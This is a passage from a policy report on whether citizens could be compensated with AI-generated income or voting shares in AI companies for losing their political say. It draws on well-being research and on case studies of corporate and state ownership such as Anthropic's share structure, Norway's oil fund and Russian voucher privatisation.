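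Chandler and Lalonde repeated the study for 1993 to 2000, and all six markers were again associated with lower suicide rates. They added two markers, a local council with a majority of women and community-run child and family services. Communities with all eight had no suicides. The repeated result makes chance a less likely explanation, but the same two researchers studied the same province both times. *Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations* (2014) describes their work as the only empirical evidence of its kind. It also suggests that the markers may reflect local autonomy as well as cultural survival, which would make the findings more relevant to political agency.

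It is much less clear that self-government prevents suicide. No community had self-government alone, and all but two of the self-governing ones had all five of the other original markers, so researchers cannot separate the effect of governing from the effect of having local schools or clinics. The cause could also run the other way. A community with fewer troubled families and more capable leaders can more easily spend years negotiating with the federal government, and would probably have fewer youth suicides even without self-government. Chandler and Lalonde acknowledge that something else might explain both self-government and lower suicide rates.

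They checked whether poverty could explain the difference in suicide rates by combining six rough measures, including crowding, unemployment and the share of income that came from the government. The link with suicide was too weak to distinguish from chance. This counts against the idea that the self-governing communities had fewer suicides simply because they were richer. But nearly all of the communities were poor, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether a large, secure income would have protected people who had no self-government. These peoples were also regaining control after the Canadian state had taken their land and forced their children into residential schools, so their experience is more relevant to Anna Stilz's argument about alien rule than to a citizen who loses one vote among millions.

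### Rich countries where citizens have little say

The Gulf monarchies seem to show that people with secure incomes can live well without a political say. The World Happiness Report ranks countries by a single question, which asks people to place their lives on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best. According to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia ranks 22nd globally in World Happiness Report 2026*, Saudi Arabia scored 6.817 out of 10 this year, just above the United States and well above the United Kingdom, which came 29th. Saudis elect no national legislature. The United Arab Emirates, where elected members fill half the seats on an advisory council, came 21st. Gulf News' *Why the UAE is still the happiest country in Arab world* gives the country's GDP per head as $69,564.

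But the Emirates' national score depends on whom the pollsters interview. Foreigners make up close to nine-tenths of the population. They chose to come, they can usually leave, and many compare their lives with those they had in poorer countries. Gallup, which runs the survey, has in the past interviewed only Gulf nationals, Arab expatriates and other foreigners who spoke enough Arabic or English for an interview. This leaves out many of the South Asian labourers who do the hardest and worst-paid work. The score is therefore not an average for everyone, and it doesn't measure how citizens feel about living on oil money without a vote. In a country that punishes dissent, some people may also hesitate to tell a stranger that they are unhappy.

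Citizens of these states get much more than cash. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2001 the public sector employed over 60% of working nationals in most of these states, and 90% in the Emirates. These jobs were secure and well paid, with light workloads, and their holders reported being happier than private-sector employees. If the jobs explain part of the satisfaction, a monthly payment might not reproduce it. Most Gulf citizens also have not lost a say they once had, so they are more like the person born after the exchange, whose contentment is hard to interpret.

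Kuwait is an exception because its voters elected a parliament that could question ministers and force them out, until the emir suspended it in May 2024 for up to four years. Kuwait ranked 13th in the 2024 edition of the happiness report, which used surveys from 2021 to 2023, and has since fallen to 40th. The timing fits the view that losing a say makes people's lives worse even in a rich country. However, the government has also stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship since the suspension, and rankings move for many reasons, so the fall is only suggestive. That view also does not easily explain why the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which never had such a parliament, rank higher than Kuwait.

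### What extra money does

Defenders of the exchange can also cite evidence from outside the Gulf that money improves lives. In 2022 Joel McGuire, Caspar Kaiser and colleagues combined 45 studies of cash transfers in poorer countries. They found that the payments produced small gains in well-being and mental health, which were still present about two years later on average. The benefits of large windfalls seem to last longer. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players five to twenty-two years after they won. Winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives than winners of small ones, although their day-to-day happiness had changed less.

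Extra money raises happiness less for people who already have plenty. In an experiment that Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn reported in 2022, two donors gave 200 people in seven countries $10,000 each. The money raised happiness about three times as much in the poorer countries as in the richer ones. The researchers detected a benefit only for people with household incomes up to about $123,000. So the farmer on $2,000 a year would probably benefit more from the money than the office worker would.

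OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund, gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 people with low incomes in Texas and Illinois, starting in late 2020. It was the largest American trial of regular payments, and another 2,000 people received $50 a month for comparison. The larger payment raised the average recipient's household income by about 40%. Those who received it reported less stress and better mental health in the first year, but by the second year the researchers could no longer find a difference between the two groups.

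The trial's recipients may have worried about the money running out, a worry that recipients under the exchange would not have. The trial also began during the pandemic, when the US government was sending cheques to both groups. Still, if people adapt that quickly to an extra $12,000 a year, the logarithmic formula probably overstates what $150,000 would do for them, because it assumes that an increase in income adds the same amount of well-being every year.

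In the same trial, David Broockman and his colleagues found no clear change in whether recipients voted and little change in their political views. This weakens the hope that transfers, by easing money worries, would give people the time and confidence to take part in politics and so help them keep their influence. There is also no sign that money satisfies the desire that leads people to vote, because recipients should then have voted less. But they were still fairly poor, and three years is a short time to lose or acquire a habit.

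### Losing a job and losing a vote

People who live without working are the large group most similar to the recipients of AI-produced wealth. Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed research on how they fare. Unemployment harms people more than the lost pay explains. After plant closures in Denmark, which has a generous welfare state, the death rate of workers who lost their jobs was 79% higher in the first year and still 11% higher twenty years later. Retired people don't work either, but over 90% of those in large American surveys are satisfied with their lives.

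Choice seems to explain much of the difference. Between 20% and 30% of retirees say they were forced to stop working, for example by an employer, an illness or a relative who needed care. In several countries, people who retired by choice report better physical and mental health than people who were forced out, even when researchers compare those with similar incomes, health and former jobs. Some of this gap may be hindsight, since people who are miserable in retirement have more reason to remember it as forced. People who choose to retire may also have more to look forward to, such as time with grandchildren or sailing.

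If the finding carries over to politics, citizens who voted for the exchange would do better under it than citizens who had it forced on them. That is plausible, but a job and a vote provide very different things. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that besides pay, work gives people a structure for their time, contact with others, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. A vote doesn't structure people's weeks and provides little company, but it may provide status and a sense of shared purpose. A study of unemployed Australians that Chan and colleagues describe linked the loss of both to lower well-being. The harm of unemployment is therefore a poor guide to how much losing a say would harm people, though some of the causes could be the same.

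Retirement is also a choice about one's own life, and the exchange does not take such choices away. The evidence on retirees may show only that people need this kind of personal control. A defender of the exchange could accept all of that evidence and say that it supports guaranteeing private liberties.

Other people's expectations also affect well-being. When unemployed people reach the usual retirement age, their well-being can rise even though their income and daily routine have not changed, because they are no longer expected to have a job. Similarly, losing a say might hurt less when nearly everyone loses it together than when a law singles out one group, as in Jason Brennan's story of the red scarves. A shared loss would be less humiliating, but it would not reduce the subordination that Niko Kolodny objects to.

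Spouses who depend on a partner's income may be a better comparison than retirees. Chan and colleagues report that these spouses' well-being depends most on whether they chose and wanted the arrangement. But financial dependence can make it harder to leave an unhappy relationship, and it leaves people exposed if the support ends. Trading a political say for a secure income removes the danger that support will end, but it gives citizens no way out and takes away the usual means of changing the terms.

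Research on unemployment also suggests that the answer may depend on how well-being is measured. Some studies find that unemployed people feel about as good from day to day as people with jobs, because they spend more time on leisure, but are clearly less satisfied with their lives as a whole. A citizen under the exchange might likewise enjoy most of her days and still think her life had got worse. A hedonist would judge her well-being by how she feels from day to day, but many other welfarists would give more weight to her own judgment of her life.

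### What nobody has tested

No study follows people who had an equal say in their national government, lost it for good and became very rich in return. No country has paid all its citizens anything like $150,000 a year. The figure for the Emirates is less than half that, and it measures output per resident, not the income each person receives.

Hong Kong is a recent example that comes closer than most to people losing their political say while their incomes are high. In 2021 Beijing cut the share of legislators residents directly elect from half to less than a quarter. But the authorities also jailed opposition politicians and forced newspapers to close, and nobody offered residents money in return. Governments that take away people's say tend to take away private liberties too, so there may never be a historical case that isolates the effect of losing a say.

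Permanence is the hardest part to study, and it could make a loss either harder or easier to live with. Avner de Shalit thinks a permanent loss is worse than a temporary one because nobody can go back. Research on illness suggests the opposite. In 2009 Dylan Smith, George Loewenstein and colleagues reported on patients who had just had a colostomy, an operation that reroutes the bowel to a bag outside the body. Over the next six months, patients whose colostomy was permanent became more satisfied with their lives. Those who might later have it reversed did not, apparently because hope kept them from getting used to it.

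Citizens who knew they would never vote again might adjust in the same way, and sooner than those who expected another election. It is unknown whether they would adjust like this to a political loss, or whether the adjustment would last. Unlike a patient, who has nobody to blame for her illness, they would go on living beside the people who had taken their say and were still using it.

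## How much say voting shares would give ordinary citizens

If having no say in collective decisions makes people's lives worse, giving them voting shares in AI companies might be better than paying them more. Shareholders would keep some influence over part of their collective life, so they would have less to be compensated for. But a citizen can own a large part of a company and still have no influence over it.

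### Votes and control

Suppose three people hold 50.1%, 5% and 44.9% of a company's votes, and a motion passes when more than half of the votes favour it. The first person decides every motion, and the other two never affect the result, although one of them has nearly half the votes. If they hold 48%, 4% and 48%, no one has a majority alone but any two do together, so the person with 4% has as much influence as each of the others.

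The lawyer John Banzhaf published a way to measure this in 1965. He counted all the ways the other voters could vote, and then how many of these would let a given voter change the result by changing her own vote. With three shareholders, the other two can vote in four ways:

| Votes held | First holder decides | Second holder decides | Third holder decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1%, 5%, 44.9% | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
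| 48%, 4%, 48% | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The Sanders bill would require each company it covers to issue as many new shares as it already has and give them to the government, according to the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*. If a founder held 60% of the votes and investors held 40%, a law like this would leave the government with 50%, the founder with 30% and the investors with 20%. With exactly half the votes, the government could block any motion but could not pass one alone. In practice it would come very close to control, because it would need only one more vote and some shareholders never vote.

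Banzhaf's measure treats every combination of votes as equally likely. But if the two 48% holders are brothers who always agree, the 4% holder has no influence. So 5% of an AI company, the stake OpenAI has reportedly offered the US government, could matter a great deal or not at all, depending on who holds the rest and what shareholders can decide.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes its five classes of stock. The public can buy only Class A shares, which carry one vote each but together never more than 49.9% of the total, however many Anthropic issues. A single Class F share carries the other 50.1% on almost everything shareholders decide. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds that share, which gives them no claim on profits.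 Anthropic warns in its filing that Class A shareholders' votes will not usually change the result.

Citizens could therefore own every Class A share and still lose any vote on which most of the founders agreed. If the founders can't agree, the votes of their Class F share split the same way as the Class A votes, so ordinary shareholders decide. The Class F share also disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

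The founders don't control the board either. A trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' share normally decides the other three. The trust has five seats for trustees, who have no financial interest in the company. Employees have a small role, because the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one of its four seats and let the staff vote on it, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Members of the public have no such role. The trustees' power is indirect, because Anthropic's filing gives them no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

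OpenAI's non-profit foundation holds 26% of the company's equity but appoints and removes every director, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Unless OpenAI changed that arrangement, a government with a 5% stake could not elect any directors, even if its shares carried votes.

Formal control has limits too. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, but he was back four days later, after staff revolted and investors put pressure on the company. The directors had the votes, but OpenAI needed its employees' work and its investors' money. Small shareholders have never had that kind of leverage, and employees would lose it if AI systems did most of the work.

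Founders' control may still make shareholders richer. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that shares in technology companies that listed with more than one class of stock since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while shares in those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Perhaps founders run companies better when nobody can remove them, or only the most promising founders can persuade investors to accept so little power. A citizen who wanted only income might be content with such shares, but the shares would do little to replace a political say.

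### From the voter to the boardroom

With a state fund, citizens' influence has to pass through several groups of officials. Under the Sanders bill, voters would elect a president and senators, who would choose commissioners, who would name representatives to each company's board. The representatives would then have to persuade other directors to instruct the managers. If people at each of these five steps did what those at the previous step wanted four times in five, managers would do what voters wanted only about a third of the time (0.8⁵). The first step would fail completely if citizens had given up their political agency in exchange for transfers.

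Norway has the most experience with this kind of ownership. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) reports that its oil fund is worth well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen. Parliament decides the ethical rules, the central bank manages the fund, and the bank's executive board delegates the daily work to a separate unit. According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Long-term value*, that unit voted on 108,325 resolutions in 2025, about 300 a day, which is more than any voter could keep track of. It followed the company board's recommendation 94% of the time. The fund backed 73 environmental proposals that year, down from 160 in 2024, and IPE, a pensions magazine, reports that the fund's managers described markets as more polarised on green issues.

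When the fund does oppose a board, it often loses. It voted against a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk that could reach $1 trillion, but shareholders approved it in November 2025 (NBR, *Tesla shareholders say yes to Elon Musk’s $1.8tr pay package*, 2025, which gives the sum in New Zealand dollars). A year later the fund announced that it would oppose Musk's pay again, according to The News International (2026). On 3 December 2026 shareholders approved the executives' pay and re-elected Musk to the board (the Chinese financial site 金融界, *特斯拉股东批准2025年高管薪酬咨询性议案*, 2026). The pay vote was advisory, so Tesla could have ignored a defeat.

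Norwegians have more influence over the fund's general rules. In October 2026 a state commission proposed letting it invest in some companies that make nuclear weapons for Norway's allies. Two parties whose votes the Labour government needs to pass its budget objected at once, according to Norway's News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026). A clear majority rejected the idea in a November poll, according to Cedar News' *Skyter ned atom-forslag* (2026). The government still has to make its own proposal after a public consultation. Voters may still lose, but ministers have to consider their views because voters can punish them at an election. This influence comes from Norwegians' votes as citizens, since none of them owns a share of the fund.

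Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but the dividend has given them little power over the fund. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for it, which cut each payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year, ruling that the dividend depended on the annual budget like other spending. Residents had no shares to sell and no vote on the fund's board, so they could respond only through state politics. In 2018 they elected a governor who had promised full dividends, but legislators refused to pay most of them, and the 2025 dividend was $1,000. This report considers an exchange in which payments are secure, so the cuts matter here only as evidence of how little control residents had.

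A government can also own voting shares but agree to limits on how it votes them. In August 2025 the US government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in return for grants it had already promised. Intel announced that the government would have no seat on the board and would vote with the board on matters needing shareholder approval, with limited exceptions. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) report in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that by July 2026 the stake was worth about five times what the government had paid. Taxpayers therefore made a large gain from a stake that gave them hardly any say as shareholders.

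### When the regulator owns shares

Critics of state ownership worry that governments will protect companies they own. Zuckerman suspects an AI wealth fund might shield AI companies from regulation and competition. The American Action Forum expects companies to use the government's seat on their boards to lobby for rules that keep rivals out and to gain an advantage in winning public contracts.

Norway has already faced a conflict of this kind. In August 2025 its fund sold its shares in Caterpillar because the Israeli army was using the company's bulldozers in Gaza. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg feared that the same ethical rules could force the fund to sell up to $230 billion of technology shares (Bloomberg, *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause*, 2025), about a tenth of its value. The US government had also publicly expressed displeasure (The Irish Times,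 *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules*, 2025). In November parliament suspended the rules by 85 votes to 17. Cecilie Hellestveit resigned from the fund's ethics council in protest and said the technology shares had never been at risk (Bloomberg, *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says*, 2025). Even if she is right, fear of losing profitable shares was enough to make a democratic parliament suspend its ethical rules within weeks.

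Governments have a similar conflict of interest even without owning shares. The US government takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, so it already gains when AI companies do well. If it also owned half of a company, it would gain about 60 cents from each extra dollar of profit (21 cents in tax plus half of the remaining 79 cents), nearly three times what it gains from tax alone. This larger stake strengthens the case for keeping safety regulators independent of whoever manages the fund.

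The American Action Forum also objects to having government representatives on the boards of rival companies. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US competition law, bars a person from being a director of two competing firms, because rivals who share directors can easily agree to stop competing. The Sanders bill forbids the commission to coordinate how companies compete, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the representatives have the same goals. This objection is serious if companies coordinate on prices, but coordination on safety could be useful. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a firm that keeps people in charge will lose business to one that does not. An owner with seats on every board could require all the firms to keep people in charge.

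Wilkins and Tucker defend public ownership on democratic grounds. They ask whether the public will get a meaningful say while a few companies remake work and public debate. They criticise the Trump administration for buying stakes in more than two dozen companies with almost no public discussion, but point out that many democracies own parts of major firms, such as Renault and Volkswagen.

Volkswagen provides evidence both for and against using voting shares to give citizens a say. The German state of Lower Saxony owns about 12% of the company but has 20% of the votes, and the most important shareholder decisions need more than 80%. The state can therefore veto them, even though the Porsche and Piëch families hold more than half the votes. An AI company could give a citizens' fund the same kind of veto without giving it half the shares. But in 2015, after Volkswagen admitted cheating on emissions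 tests, Lower Saxony's premier Stephan Weil, who sat on its supervisory board, let the company see his speech about the scandal before he gave it to the state parliament. He said he only wanted to check facts and that he had kept his criticisms. Voters could judge that explanation at the next election, but citizens who had given up their political say would be unable to remove the rulers who held the state's veto.

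### When citizens hold the shares

If citizens own shares directly, officials no longer vote for them, but the citizens have to vote themselves. Individual investors in the United States cast about 30% of the votes attached to their shares, while institutions cast over 80%. Suppose citizens own 60% of an AI company, a founder owns 25% and investment firms own 15%. If citizens cast 30% of their votes, that is 18% of the company's total. The founder and the investment firms together have 40%, so they can win even if every citizen who votes opposes them.

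In a 2022 paper, the finance researchers Alon Brav, Matthew Cain and Jonathon Zytnick studied nearly complete records of US shareholder voting. Individuals were more likely to vote if they owned more shares, but some voted even when they had almost no chance of affecting the result. Those who voted tended to vote against the managers of companies that had done badly. So some small shareholders seem to value voting for its own sake, like the Indonesian villagers in Olken's experiment. AI assistants could raise turnout by voting according to each person's wishes, but anyone who secretly controlled the assistants could then decide the result.

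Citizens may also sell their shares. Between 1992 and 1994 Russia gave almost everyone, about 144 million people, a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs for a few dollars, and others put them into investment funds that collapsed or disappeared. Employees got cheap shares in their own firms, but managers often bought those shares from them. The economists Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky found that by 2003 twenty-two business owners or groups controlled roughly two-fifths of the industry in their survey.

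Voucher sales were only part of the cause. In 1995 the government also handed stakes in some of the best oil and metal companies to a few bankers through rigged auctions. Many Russians had sold their vouchers because inflation had wiped out their savings. People with $150,000 a year would be under less pressure to sell, but they would still have a reason to sell votes that never changed a result, just as a buyer has a reason to save $400 by choosing shares without votes.

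The economist John Roemer proposed a way to stop the rich from buying poorer people's shares in *A Future for Socialism* (1994). Every adult would receive the same number of coupons, and only coupons could buy shares in large companies. People could exchange one company's shares for another's, so they could still make bad investments, but they could not sell shares or coupons for cash. They would receive dividends in ordinary money. When they died, their holdings would return to the state, which would give coupons to the next generation.

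Roemer also argued that equal ownership would change what owners want. Suppose a company can make an extra $1 billion by dropping a safety precaution, at a cost of $20 to each of 100 million citizens. If the citizens own equal shares, each gains $10 and loses $20, so they all have a reason to vote against the change. Someone with 10% of the shares would gain $100 million and have a strong reason to vote for it. This partly answers the worry that citizens who live on AI profits will vote for whatever raises those profits, because equal owners lose on average when they allow a harm that costs the public more than the company gains.

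Coupons would not make people attentive, however, and Roemer expected banks to do most of the supervising of managers. A rich person could also get around the ban on selling by paying citizens to keep their shares and vote as he wished. Governments could outlaw this, as they outlaw buying votes in elections, but someone would have to enforce the law against very rich people.

### What votes inside companies change

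Votes at work have changed less than supporters or opponents expected. In *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), the economists Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer reviewed research on laws, mostly European, that give workers seats on company boards or a say through works councils. They found that these laws had no effect or small positive effects on wages, productivity and job security. Comparing countries before and after such reforms, they found no effect on the economy as a whole or on relations between workers and employers.

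One of their explanations is that the laws give workers little authority. In Germany's largest companies, employees fill half the seats on the supervisory board, but they can't block a decision because the shareholders can choose the chair, who has an extra vote in a tie. Another explanation is that workers in these countries already have strong unions and informal ways of being heard, so board seats add little. Citizens who had lost all other influence might gain more from a vote in a company, though they would also have no union to help them use it.

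In 1991 Finland gave employees of firms with at least 150 staff a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer compared these firms with smaller ones and found that the larger firms became slightly more productive. Their workers were no less likely to quit, and the effects on workers' health, pay and opinion of their jobs were small at best. Interviews suggested that the representatives helped managers and staff share information but did not give workers much more power.

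More direct participation may do more than voting shares. The psychologists Sherry Wu and Elizabeth Levy Paluck randomly assigned work groups in a Chinese textile factory to hold short weekly meetings in which workers led the discussion and supervisors mostly listened. After six weeks, those workers were producing about 10% more than a comparison group and were more satisfied with their jobs. They also became more willing to question authority outside the factory. But they worked together and could see the results of their discussions. A citizen who fills in an annual ballot for a company she has never visited is unlikely to get the same benefit.

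### Whether shareholders' rights could outlast political rights

The main objection to relying on voting shares is that rulers who had taken away everyone's political say could also cancel the shares or rewrite the company law they depend on. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the main owner of Yukos, Russia's largest oil company, when the authorities arrested him in 2003. The state then demanded huge sums in back taxes and auctioned the company's main production unit, which ended up with a state oil company. Khodorkovsky was one of the richest people in the country and could not protect his property from the government, so a citizen with a few hundred shares would have little chance of doing so.

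Supporters of shared ownership can reply that it gives citizens a second source of leverage besides their political say. Suppose there is a 10% chance that rulers take away citizens' political say and a 10% chance that they take away their shareholder rights. If the two are independent, the chance of losing both is only 1%. But if whoever captures the state can also rewrite company law, citizens who lose one will usually lose the other, and the chance of losing both is close to 10%.

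Some kinds of ownership would depend less on the state than others. Shares in foreign companies would depend on foreign courts. Trammell and Ho imagine switches that would let citizens turn off their own machines, and these might work without any court. Rulers might also hesitate to cancel the shares of millions of people at once, since foreign investors would worry that their own property could be next. These protections could delay a determined government, but they rely on citizens being able to act together after losing every other means of doing so.

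The reply is stronger while elections still work. Citizens who controlled AI companies could protect their political votes by using their shareholder votes to stop the companies from funding politicians, selling surveillance systems to the police or replacing civil servants with software that only the companies understand. Shared ownership would probably do more to prevent the loss of political agency than to make up for it afterwards.

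### Whether a vote in a company is political agency

A vote in most companies gives people very little influence over their collective life. Shareholders usually elect directors and approve mergers or changes to the company's charter, while the board runs the business. Shareholders who dislike the result can sell their shares, whereas a citizen who dislikes a law still has to obey it. People with more shares also normally get more votes, so Niko Kolodny would still object that large shareholders had power over small ones, even if the company paid everyone $150,000 a year.

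Voting shares in a company with the powers of a state can give their owners a kind of political power. From 1765 the East India Company collected taxes in Bengal and ran much of its government. Under a law of 1773, a shareholder in London needed £1,000 of stock to have one vote and £10,000 to have four, the maximum. These votes helped decide who governed millions of people, but the people of Bengal had no vote unless they owned stock. In 1784 the British Parliament put the company's rule in India under a government board and took away most of the shareholders' power to overrule its decisions, so shareholders had kept that power only as long as the state allowed.

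If AI companies ran a country's hospitals, courts and police, an effective vote in those companies could also be political agency. Robert Dahl's argument would then apply fully, since everyone under a company's authority would have a claim to a vote, whether or not they owned any of it. Equal shares that nobody could sell would come close to one vote per person, and if the companies were the government, those votes could restore much of the agency citizens had lost.

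Voting shares would give a say only to people who received them. The American proposals would give the benefits and any votes to Americans or their government, but people all over the world use American companies' AI systems and could come to depend on them. If those companies gained state-like power abroad, a nurse in Nairobi might live under American shareholders' decisions without a vote, as people in Bengal once lived under decisions made in London.
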